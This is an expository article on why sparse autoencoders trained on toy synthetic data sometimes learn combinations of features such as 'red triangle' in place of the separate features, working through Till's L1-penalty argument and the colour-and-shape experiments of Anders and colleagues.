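# Toy models in which sparse autoencoders learn combinations of features instead of their parts

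## What a sparse autoencoder does and why synthetic data is used to test it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction represents one thing a person could name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand neural networks by taking their computations apart. In their interim report *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge showed that an SAE could recover known directions from artificial data. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer language model and found thousands of directions, most of which they could interpret.

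If the features "red" and "triangle" often occur together, an SAE may learn a unit for "red triangle" and none for "red" or "triangle". Researchers have studied this problem mainly in toy models, where they choose the true directions and can check whether the SAE found them. They disagree about what the results mean. Some blame the training objective, some think the combinations were the right answer for the data, and some find that SAEs learn the separate features once the data are varied enough.

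### Activations, features and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation. A layer of 512 neurons gives 512 numbers, which one can treat as a point (or a vector) in a space of 512 dimensions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the standard assumption about such a vector as

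$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

Here each $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 whose direction represents one feature, and $a_i$ is the feature's amplitude, or how strongly it is present. Under the linear representation hypothesis, if "red" is one direction and "triangle" another, the activation for a red triangle is the sum of the two.

An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions ($m>n$), which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. When features were mostly absent, it stored more of them, with some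 interference if two were active at once.

Superposition makes the features hard to recover from the activation. There are more unknown amplitudes than numbers in the activation, so ordinary linear algebra gives no unique answer. Sparsity makes the problem tractable, because far fewer sets of amplitudes fit the activation if only a handful of features are active on any one input.

### The autoencoder and its loss

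An SAE has two halves. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, that is, of one hidden unit of the SAE. The encoder determines whether the latent fires and how strongly, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the whole set of decoder columns is its dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072. (They call the latents themselves "features". In work on synthetic data it helps to keep "feature" for a direction that the experimenter put in and "latent" for whatever the SAE learned.)

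Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the data set $X$. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations on the input, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the experimenter picks. Increasing $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

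The decoder columns must have length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction. If a latent fires at 2 and its column has length 1, making the column ten times longer and the activation ten times smaller reduces the latent's share of the penalty from 2 to 0.2, but its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same. Further rescaling could bring the penalty close to zero. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, describe this rescaling as a way of cheating on the penalty, and they prevent it by resetting every column to length 1 at each training step.

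Even with that fixed, the L1 penalty distorts the answer a little. A commenter on the Conjecture report gave the example of a single latent that has to reproduce the number 2, with $\lambda=1$. If it outputs $y$, the loss is $(2-y)^2+y$, which is smallest at $y=1.5$. More generally, a latent working alone outputs $\lambda/2$ less than the true amplitude $a$, or 0 if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$.

What researchers really want to keep low is the number of active latents, not their sum. The average number active on one input is called L0. Because a count changes in jumps, it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and the L1 penalty serves as a smooth substitute. (Some newer SAEs do without the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.)

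For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, with "red" at (1, 0) and "triangle" at (0, 1). An SAE of width 3 has decoder columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its latent activations on three inputs are (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5). The numbers of active latents are 1, 1 and 2, so L0 is about 1.33. The activations sum to 2, 1 and 1.5, so the average L1 norm is 1.5. If the biases are zero, the SAE reconstructs the third input as (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4).

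Comparing each latent's column with the true features shows what the latent stands for. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The first column has a cosine similarity of 1 with "red". The third has 0.6 with "red" and 0.8 with "triangle", so it is a mixture that leans towards "triangle". An even mixture would be (0.71, 0.71), with a similarity of 0.71 to each feature, so any cutoff for calling a feature "recovered" has to be well above 0.71.

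The comparison uses the decoder because the encoder has to detect a feature in the presence of similar ones. Bricken and colleagues observed that the encoder weights tilt away from the decoder directions to reduce confusion between similar features. In a replication that Neel Nanda contributed to their paper, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

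### Two dictionaries for coloured shapes

The usual example of combinations is coloured shapes, which neurons could represent in different ways. It comes from *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note that borrows its pictures from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Anders and colleagues list three shapes (circle, triangle, square) and five colours (white, red, green, blue, black). Every object has one shape and one colour, and two dictionaries suit such data.

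| | Factored dictionary | Conjunction dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each | colour or shape | colour–shape pair |
| Latents needed | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Active on a red triangle | "red" and "triangle" | "red triangle" |
| L0 with one object per input | 2 | 1 |

The gap in size grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 latents in the factored dictionary and 100 in the other.

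Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use "red triangle" to illustrate the problem and credit the idea to Wattenberg and Viégas, whose own example comes from a real language model. In the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, Wattenberg and Viégas found one latent for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and another for prepositions in text about poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions. Each of these latents seems to combine a word class with a topic, though nobody can check whether the model represents the two separately.

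The conjunction code has advantages over the factored code. Olah points out that it can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without ambiguity, whereas adding up "red", "circle", "blue" and "square" gives the same sum as for a blue circle and a red square. It also lets a later neuron make distinctions that it couldn't make from the factored code. For example, a neuron reading the conjunction code can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. A neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the factored code can't do this. The sums for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same total as those for a black triangle and a white circle, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the last two are below it.

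The factored code also has an advantage: a person can understand all fifteen objects by understanding eight parts. A network may use either code. A linear classifier could predict "red" from the conjunction code by adding up the three red units, but Olah does not think that code should be described as having a "red" feature. So an SAE with fifteen conjunction latents describes the network accurately if the network stores colour-shape pairs, but not if it stores colours and shapes separately.

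### Why the test needs known features

The SAE's own output doesn't show which of these is the case. When colour and shape are equally strong, both dictionaries reconstruct all fifteen objects perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. L0 is lower for the conjunction dictionary whichever code the network uses, which is the starting point of the argument that sparsity rewards combinations. Looking at the latents doesn't help much either, since a latent that fires only on red triangles is very easy to label even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

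A language model has no list of true features to check an SAE against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure that could serve the purpose test loss serves in ordinary machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory. Researchers now rely on indirect scores, and Chanin (2026) checked several of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. For one score, spurious correlation removal, the experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, switches off the latents most closely tied to the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin computed this score for SAEs trained on synthetic data, where their true quality was known. When he switched off many latents, the SAEs with higher true quality tended to score worse.

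Synthetic data comes with a known list of true features, which is not available for real models. Elhage and colleagues gave this as their reason for using it, and the method has changed little since. The experimenter picks a set of feature directions, randomly decides which features are active on each input, draws an amplitude for each active feature, and adds up the scaled directions. The experimenter trains the SAE on these sums alone, then compares its decoder columns with the original directions. In some studies, a small network first learns its own way of storing the features, and the SAE trains on that network's hidden layer. Anders and colleagues did this with two sets of two features.

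The Conjecture team summarised the comparison with the mean max cosine similarity, which takes each true feature's cosine similarity to the closest latent's decoder column and averages these values over all features. For coloured shapes at right angles and of equal strength, a perfect factored dictionary scores 1. A dictionary of only conjunctions still scores 0.71, although none of its latents matches an individual feature. A dictionary with all eight parts and all fifteen pairs also scores 1, because the measure ignores every latent that isn't some feature's best match. The average can therefore hide a complete failure to find the parts or a large number of extra conjunctions.

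*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses stricter measures. It pairs each latent with at most one feature before averaging, and also checks whether each latent fires on the same inputs as the feature it most resembles.

### The 2022 result

The oldest of these tests on SAEs is also one of the most encouraging. The Conjecture team drew 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space and generated data in which about five features were active at a time. When the L1 penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. At a width of 512, it recovered the true features over a broad range of penalties, from about 0.03 to 0.3. With the penalty fixed at 0.1, it recovered nearly all of them at widths from one to eight times the number of features, though recovery declined slowly as the width increased.

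Those penalty values do not carry over to other studies because the team divided the L1 term by the SAE's width, a choice one of them later called silly. This division weakens the penalty as the width grows, which probably also explains part of their finding that wider SAEs need larger penalties.

The way the team made features occur together matters most for the question of combinations. For each input, they drew a sample from a normal distribution with a random but fixed covariance matrix, so that some pairs of features tended to get high values together. They converted each value into a number between 0 and 1 using the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. They then lowered these numbers exponentially along the list of features, to make later features rarer, and rescaled them to give five active features on average. They used each resulting number as the probability that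 its feature was active, and made a separate random draw for each feature. Active features got an amplitude between 0 and 1.

The correlation in this procedure is mild. It affects the odds for two features, but each is still drawn separately, so even in a strongly linked pair, one can fire without the other. The features are also rare. With five of 512 active, an average feature is present on about 1% of inputs, and two unrelated features would occur together on about one input in 10,000. Each would then appear without the other about 99 times out of 100, whereas in coloured shapes no colour ever appears without a shape. The team wrote that they had not tried different levels of correlation, and listed this as one possible reason why their measurements on a small language model differed so much from those on the toy data. The 2022 result shows that an SAE can find parts that mostly occur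 separately, but it provides little evidence about parts that mostly occur together.

Recovery has also been less clean in larger simulations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Like the Conjecture team, they start with a correlated normal sample, but they apply a threshold to it directly instead of making the second draw, so two perfectly correlated features with equal firing rates would always fire together. The correlations in the standard version are weak, however. Many of the features also form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. None of the five types of SAE they trained recovered the features perfectly, but these SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. They chose this width because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow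 as well, but it means that their result differs from the 2022 one in both SAE width and data.

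## The case that the training objective rewards combinations

In his February 2024 post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty can make an SAE use its latents for common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. He added that if combinations take up the latents, some rarer features may not be represented by any latent, even as part of a combination. Till ran no experiment but compared the losses of dictionaries that an SAE could learn, so most of his argument can be checked by hand.

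Till uses "true feature" to mean, roughly, a direction that encodes one understandable quantity, changes the network's output in a sensible way when switched on or off, and has no simpler parts. In a network that stores colour and shape separately, a "red triangle" direction could easily meet the first two conditions but would fail the third.

### What a conjunction latent saves

Suppose features 1 and 2 have orthogonal unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ and both fire with amplitude 1, so the activation is $v_1+v_2$. A factored dictionary reproduces it with two latents that each fire at 1, for an L1 norm of 2. A single conjunction latent with the unit-length decoder column $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ reproduces it by firing at $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is identical, but the L1 norm is about 0.59 lower.

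Representing two features with one combined latent lowers the L1 norm by an amount that depends on their amplitudes and the angle between them. For features at right angles with amplitudes $a$ and $b$, the reduction is $a+b-\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. This is small when one feature is much weaker than the other. With amplitudes of 1 and 0.1, for example, the norm drops only from 1.1 to about 1.005. If both amplitudes are 1 but the features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, their sum has length √3 and the reduction is 0.27. The reduction is larger when more features are combined. For three features at right angles, each with amplitude 1, the norm drops from 3 to 1.73.

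Other ways of enforcing sparsity create a similar incentive. *C²R* (2026) contains a proof for two latents that the L1 penalty and TopK (which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents) both strictly favour merged directions over separate ones when the reconstruction is equally good. Under TopK, the gain is that one active latent does the work of two, which leaves a place free for some other feature. (The free place has value only if the input contains more features than $k$ allows.)

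Researchers who design new kinds of SAE now often take the incentive for granted. *Tree SAE* (2026) and Martin-Linares and Ling use it to explain "red triangle" latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites Till as having shown that SAEs may increase sparsity by inventing features. "Shown" is a bit strong for a post without experiments, but Till's arithmetic for the gain in sparsity is correct.

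### Three features and three latents

The saving above assumes that the SAE has a latent to spare. In Till's example it has none, so a conjunction can only get a latent by displacing a feature. A network has three features at right angles, and features 1 and 2 are much more common than feature 3. The SAE has three latents. Ideally it would learn the dictionary {1, 2, 3}, but Till argues that it may learn {1, 2, 1+2}, which has one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, one for the two together, and none for feature 3.

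Till describes the trade-off in words. To put numbers on it, let every amplitude be 1. With the usual undershoot of λ/2, a latent working alone on a target amplitude $a$ has a loss of

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2+\lambda\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)=\lambda a-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

The target is 1 for a part latent and √2 for the conjunction latent. If no latent can represent feature 3, the SAE reconstructs it as zero and the squared error is 1.

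| Active features | Loss with {1, 2, 3} | Loss with {1, 2, 1+2} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | λ − λ²/4 | λ − λ²/4 |
| 1 and 2 together | 2λ − λ²/2 | √2 λ − λ²/4 |
| 3 alone | λ − λ²/4 | 1 |

The dictionaries differ only on the last two rows. Each time features 1 and 2 fire together, the conjunction lowers the loss by (2 − √2)λ − λ²/4. Each time feature 3 fires, its absence raises the loss by 1 − λ + λ²/4, which equals (1 − λ/2)². If $p_{12}$ is the frequency of the joint event and $p_3$ that of feature 3, then {1, 2, 1+2} has the lower average loss when

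$$\frac{p_{12}}{p_3}>\frac{(1-\lambda/2)^2}{(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda-\lambda^2/4}$$

At λ = 0.1 the right-hand side is about 16. The conjunction lowers the loss by 0.056 per joint event, and leaving out feature 3 raises it by 0.90 each time that feature occurs, so the joint event has to be about 16 times as common as feature 3 for {1, 2, 1+2} to have the lower loss. The factor is about 4.7 at λ = 0.3 and about 56 at λ = 0.03. With a very strong penalty of λ = 1 it drops below 1, so {1, 2, 1+2} can have the lower loss even when feature 3 is somewhat more common than the joint event.

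*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* points out that the most and least frequent features in language data have very different probabilities, and a factor of 16 is small by comparison. So Till's worry about rare features seems reasonable, at least as far as the loss is concerned.

But the inequality compares only these two dictionaries, and a third may have a lower loss than either. Suppose feature 2 never fires without feature 1, in which case the two features are called nested. A latent for feature 2 alone is then useless, and the dictionary {1, 1+2, 3} lowers the loss on every joint event while still representing feature 3. Its loss is lower than that of the other two dictionaries, however rare feature 3 is. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, treats it as known that the exact objective merges nested features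 in the two-feature case.

### The encoder that the argument needs

The conjunction saves nothing if the latents for features 1 and 2 keep firing alongside it. Till therefore assumed that the encoder would learn negative weights, so that each part latent switches off when the other feature is present. A commenter asked to see actual biases, since feature 1 on its own already points partly along the direction 1+2 and could set off the conjunction latent by mistake. Another commenter supplied an encoder that works. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the amplitudes of the two features, its three units are

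$$\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) && \text{(1 and not 2)}\\
u_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) && \text{(2 and not 1)}\\
u_{12}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) && \text{(both)}
\end{aligned}$$

If the decoder columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the reconstruction is perfect and exactly one unit fires on each of the three inputs that the commenter had in mind. (To give the last column length 1, one divides it by √2 and multiplies the weights and bias of $u_{12}$ by √2.) Other amplitudes cause trouble:

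| Input | $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_{12}$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1 | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 0, 0, 3 | (3, 3) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When feature 1 fires alone at twice its usual strength, the "both" unit also fires, and the reconstruction wrongly includes feature 2. When both features fire at half strength, no unit fires.

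Different weights can't fix this. A "both" unit must stay inactive when either feature fires alone, however strongly, so its weight on each feature must be zero or negative. Its bias can't be positive either, or a faint feature would activate it. But a unit with no positive weights and no positive bias never fires. If the weakest possible amplitude is more than half the strongest, a unit can still fire on the pair and not on either feature alone. Even then, its output doesn't accurately reflect how strongly the pair is firing, because the threshold that keeps it inactive on single features also shifts its output on pairs.

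In his post, Till assumes that features 1 and 2 fire together in roughly fixed proportions. That is not quite enough, because the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same proportions and the encoder above gets only one of them right. Till acknowledged a version of this difficulty in a comment, where he said he didn't think an SAE with only one hidden layer could prevent latents from firing on nearby input directions unless all inputs had equal magnitude.

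Part latents don't have this problem when the features are at right angles. A unit that responds to $x_1$ but not $x_2$ tracks feature 1 at any strength, apart from the constant undershoot of λ/2. The factors of 16 and 4.7 are therefore best cases for the conjunction. When amplitudes vary, {1, 2, 1+2} also has a reconstruction error that the table of losses leaves out, so the joint event would have to be even more common.

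In {1, 2, 1+2}, the decoder columns for features 1 and 2 match the true directions perfectly, so a test of the decoder columns alone would count both features as recovered. But because of the gating, the latent for feature 1 is inactive whenever feature 2 is present, so using it to detect feature 1 would miss every case where both features occur.

### A toy run in the comments

Another commenter on Till's post agreed with the argument and shared a small experiment. The commenter trained an SAE on true features that were all at right angles, and fixed the decoder bias at zero because an SAE that small would otherwise use the bias in ways that make the decoder columns hard to interpret. None of the latents matched an individual feature. The commenter added a larger example with the same result, but described the original run as a minimal proof of concept that could not show what would happen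 in a larger model.

The outcome is more extreme than Till's example, which keeps a latent for feature 1 and another for feature 2 and loses only the rare feature 3. One would expect an SAE to have no part latents if the parts seldom or never fire alone, since part latents would then have little or no use. The run shows that training can lead to combinations, which a comparison of losses can't establish by itself, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Till found the results hard to follow and asked for a more detailed write-up.

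Till later commented on another set of toy experiments, in which many SAEs failed to reach what he took to be the optimal solution. He wrote that his own post had been about the training objective being wrong, and that difficulty optimising it was an additional problem.

### Two objections that Till considers

In the three-feature example, losing feature 3 hurts the reconstruction, so lowering λ enough might make the SAE learn it. The inequality partly supports this, since the required factor rises from 16 to 56 when λ falls from 0.1 to 0.03. But Till argues that a weak penalty also gives up the sparsity that makes the latents interpretable. If λ is too small, the SAE can represent features by arbitrary mixtures of latents, and he sees no reason why some value in between must avoid both problems.

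As evidence, he points out that Bricken and colleagues tried several values of λ and still found closely related latents everywhere in their SAEs. This supports the claim that no good λ exists only if those latents are conjunctions, which he also conjectured. Without this evidence, the claim is a possibility he raises, and the three-feature example doesn't settle it.

One could also make the SAE wider. With four latents it can learn {1, 2, 3, 1+2}, which recovers feature 3 but keeps the conjunction. Till accepts this for features that always fire together in the same proportions. Because the conjunction no longer displaces another feature, any joint event, however rare, is now enough for {1, 2, 3, 1+2} to have a lower loss than {1, 2, 3}, at equal amplitudes and with a working encoder.

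If the proportions vary, Till expects the SAE to use extra latents for more versions of the same pair, such as "feature 1 strong, feature 2 weak", which may again leave feature 3 without a latent. This can happen, but the inputs must be more common relative to feature 3 than before, because each extra latent saves less. For example, the dictionary {1, 2, 1+2} already represents an input with amplitudes (2, 1) with an L1 norm of 1 + √2, or 2.41, using the even conjunction plus some of feature 1. A latent for this exact mixture would lower the norm to √5, or 2.24. That saves only 0.18, compared with 0.59 for the original conjunction. At λ = 0.1, such inputs would have to be about 50 times as common as feature 3 before the new latent reduced the loss more than a latent for feature 3 would.

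That weakens Till's reply for any one pair. His broader point is that a real network has very many features, and many groups of them occur together in varying proportions. Even if an SAE were wide enough for all the common combinations and all the rare features, the parts would be hard to find among combinations with only slightly different meanings. He proposed penalising decoder columns that point in similar directions. *OrtSAE* later turned this idea into a training method.

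### Feature splitting as possible evidence

Till thought his argument could explain feature splitting, a pattern in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. In wider SAEs, groups of more specific latents with similar decoder directions replaced single latents. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose split into separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and for "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

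Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the narrow, specific features are the real ones. In their account, the network stores many similar features close together, a small SAE represents each cluster with a single latent, and an SAE of unlimited width would recover every feature.

Till conjectured nearly the opposite, that the network may have separate features for "the", mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra, all roughly at right angles. A narrow SAE would learn the frequent conjunction of "the" with mathematical prose, and a wider one would have room for rarer conjunctions that also include topology or abstract algebra. If the SAE learns enough conjunctions to cover the contexts where "the" appears, it needs no separate latent for "the".

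Both accounts predict that related latents will have similar directions. In Till's account, the similarity comes from shared parts. If the parts are equally strong and at right angles, a latent for "the" in mathematics would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a latent for "the" in physics. The similarity would rise to 0.67 for latents that share two of their three parts, such as "the" with mathematics and topology, and "the" with mathematics and abstract algebra. A commenter on his post reported that latents in an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. But clusters of similar true features would also produce this result.

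Some details in the original paper fit Till's account well. Bricken and colleagues report that small dictionaries often have latents for a context or for a token, which split into latents for tokens in particular contexts as the dictionary grows. They also observed that the refinement is more complex than a tree, because latents at one width can both split and merge at the next. Conjunctions would produce this pattern, since "the" in topology is a special case of both "the" and topology.

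Another observation by Bricken and colleagues counts against Till's proposal. Some latents in their narrow SAEs fired on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. They found this odd, because the network could learn what usually follows a given token without using the layer they were studying. They concluded that the layer holds many features for "P" in different contexts, which a narrow SAE combines into one latent. If so, the layer represents tokens in particular contexts, and the separate "the" feature that Till proposed may not exist there. However, they inferred this from what would be useful for the network to store and did not measure it directly.

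As a test, Till suggested training an SAE with his penalty on similar directions, looking for latents for "the" and for mathematical prose, and checking whether their sum gives the direction that an ordinary SAE assigns to "the" in mathematical prose. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* takes a related approach, training a second SAE on the decoder columns of a first to break the first SAE's latents into smaller pieces. This breakdown would be expected if the latents were conjunctions, but it doesn't rule out the other account, since similar features in a cluster also share a direction that the second SAE could pick out.

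More recent evidence casts doubt on how general splitting is. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs of width 4,096 had a match in every wider SAE they trained, up to a width of 131,072.

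## The colour-and-shape experiment and the reply that it found the data's own axes

A month after Till's post, Evan Anders, Clement Neo, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jessica Howard tested his argument on synthetic data. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (March 2024), they reported that their SAEs learned combinations of features at almost every setting they tried, and attributed this to the L1 penalty. Two commenters replied that the combinations were the natural directions of the data, so the SAEs had arguably worked as intended.

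The experiment is two-dimensional, so one can work out by hand which dictionary the penalty favours. This calculation supports the readers' reply on the first data set, but only partly on the second. On the third, the penalty favours the separate features, so something else must explain why many SAEs missed them.

### Two colours and two shapes

Olah's grid of colours and shapes inspired the experiment, which used two sets of two features. The post labels them $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, but they are easier to think of as red, blue, triangle and circle. In the basic version, every input has exactly one colour and one shape, and each of the four pairs makes up a quarter of the data. Each feature is therefore active on half of all inputs. Because there are four features and four pairs, the SAEs' four latents were enough for a dictionary of either the features or the pairs.

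An input is a list of four amplitudes between 0 and 1. A blue triangle might be [0, 0.8, 0.5, 0], with blue at 0.8 and triangle at 0.5. The SAEs did not train on these lists, however. A small network first compressed each list $x$ into two numbers $h$ and tried to restore the original from them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Elhage and colleagues used this network in their work on superposition. Anders and colleagues trained it on 10,000 batches of 1,000 inputs, then trained SAEs on $h$. They chose two hidden dimensions so that they could draw every direction on a page.

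The trained network placed red and blue at opposite ends of one line, and triangle and circle at opposite ends of a second, perpendicular line. The arrangement surprised the team because superposition usually requires features that are mostly absent.

A small example suggests why this works. Suppose red is at (1, 0), blue at (−1, 0), triangle at (0, 1) and circle at (0, −1), with zero biases. The blue triangle above becomes $h$ = (−0.8, 0.5). Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives (−0.8, 0.8, 0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which restores [0, 0.8, 0.5, 0] exactly. Red and blue can share a line without interference because they never occur together. The team noted in a footnote that their data might well count as sparse under a better definition of sparsity than one based on how often each feature occurs.

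### Two crosses in one plane

In this plane, the four features point along the horizontal and vertical axes, and the four pairs point along the diagonals. With both amplitudes at 1, a red triangle is at (1, 1) and a blue circle is at (−1, −1). The directions in a factored dictionary form a cross along the axes, and those in a conjunction dictionary form the same cross turned by 45 degrees.

Either cross can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly if each latent's encoder weights match its decoder column and the encoder has no bias. A latent then fires only when the input points at least partly in its direction. This layout needs no threshold, unlike the conjunctions in Till's three-feature example, whose threshold failed when amplitudes varied.

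The conjunction dictionary can even represent a colour without a shape. For red alone at (1, 0), the latents for "red triangle" and "red circle" both fire at 0.71. Their sum is

$$0.71\times(0.71,\,0.71)+0.71\times(0.71,\,-0.71)\approx(1,\,0)$$

The triangle and the circle cancel because they point in opposite directions.

As a result, a latent can fire on inputs that lack the combination it represents. For example, a red triangle with red at 0.9 and triangle at 0.3 lies at (0.9, 0.3). The "red triangle" latent fires on it at 0.85, but the "red circle" latent also fires, at 0.42. The "red circle" latent fires on every red circle, on red triangles whose colour is stronger than their shape, and on blue circles whose shape is stronger than their colour. If the two amplitudes are independent, these groups make up a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the data, so only half of the inputs on which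 the latent fires are red circles, even though its decoder direction is exactly the conjunction of red and circle.

### The data and the training

The team used three kinds of data, which differ in how the amplitudes of colour and shape relate to each other and in whether a feature can occur alone.

| Condition | Amplitudes of colour and shape | Inputs with only one feature | Where the activations lie |
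|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amplitudes | the same number | none | on the two diagonals |
| Independent amplitudes | two separate draws | none | all over a square |
| Single features added | two separate draws | 50% or 75% | in the square and on the axes |

The third condition lets features occur alone, which should weaken an objection the team anticipated. The objection is that if every input contains a colour and a shape, the pairs are the natural description of the data and the separate features matter less.

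In the 75% version, each of the four pairs makes up 6.25% of the data and each feature occurs alone on 18.75%. The summary of the post describes this as showing the SAE the true features 75% of the time, but the share is lower for any single feature. Red is active on 31.25% of inputs and occurs alone on 18.75%, so it is alone in 60% of its appearances. In the 50% version, it is alone in a third of them.

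The SAEs had the usual encoder and decoder, with decoder columns of length 1, but the team changed the loss slightly. They divided the squared error on each input by the squared length of the activation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_h\left(\frac{\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2}{\|h\|_2^2}+\lambda\|f\|_1\right)$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of inputs in a batch. With this change, an SAE that outputs zero always has an error of 1, however large the activations are. A 10% error also adds the same amount to the reconstruction error for a faint input as for a strong one, but the L1 penalty is still larger for the strong one.

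They tried all 25 combinations of five learning rates (0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003) and five values of λ (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1). Each SAE trained on 128 million samples in 125,000 batches. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and fell over the last fifth. For each setting, they trained several SAEs from different random starting points and looked most closely at the one with the lowest loss.

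### What the SAEs learned

With equal amplitudes, the team showed five SAEs in detail, all trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.3. Four found none of the true features, and the fifth found only one. The SAE with the lowest loss had latents for pairs, such as one for $x_2$ and $y_1$ (a blue triangle). Changing the learning rate or λ did not reliably fix this. The latents were also often some way off the exact diagonals, which is a separate training problem.

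The SAEs found the pairs more cleanly when the amplitudes were independent, although the team had expected the pairs to be less prominent. Almost all of the SAEs learned exact pairs at every setting. A few with a high learning rate and a low λ found the true features, but others at those same settings learned pairs and had a lower loss, so the objective favoured the pairs there.

Adding inputs with only one feature helped somewhat. When 75% of inputs had a single feature, the lowest-loss SAE found the true features at some settings, which had never happened without such inputs, but at others it learned combinations. The team saw no clear pattern across learning rates and values of λ. They described recovery as more likely than before but "still not a sure thing", and gave no recovery rate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

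They concluded that the L1 penalty can make SAEs learn combinations, even when most inputs contain a single feature. They also tried penalising similar decoder directions, as Till had proposed, but this did not help because both crosses have the same angles between their arms.

### The objection that the SAE never had the original axes

Ali Shehper argued in a comment that the SAEs had succeeded. An SAE trains only on the points in the plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes can describe those points. The team chose one pair when they generated the data, but the SAE has no access to that choice. It still learned four directions in two opposite pairs, which matches what the team had put in except for the rotation. He expected the problem to remain whatever terms one added to the loss, because a different set of features could have generated the same data. He noted that he had not worked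 this out formally.

Suppose the two active features always have equal amplitudes, and a second experimenter instead starts with four features, "red triangle", "red circle", "blue triangle" and "blue circle", activates exactly one on each input, and draws its amplitude between 0 and √2. The resulting points have the same distribution as the original data, so no method that looks only at the points could tell which experimenter produced them. The second experimenter's description is simpler because it needs one active feature per input instead of two.

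The objection is weaker for independent amplitudes. The points now fill a square, and a point's position along the horizontal axis gives no information about its position along the vertical axis. But a point far out along one diagonal must be close to zero on the other. Independent component analysis, a standard method for finding directions with statistically independent coordinates, could therefore recover the original axes from enough of these points. So the data do contain information about the experimenter's choice of axes, but the SAE objective doesn't use it.

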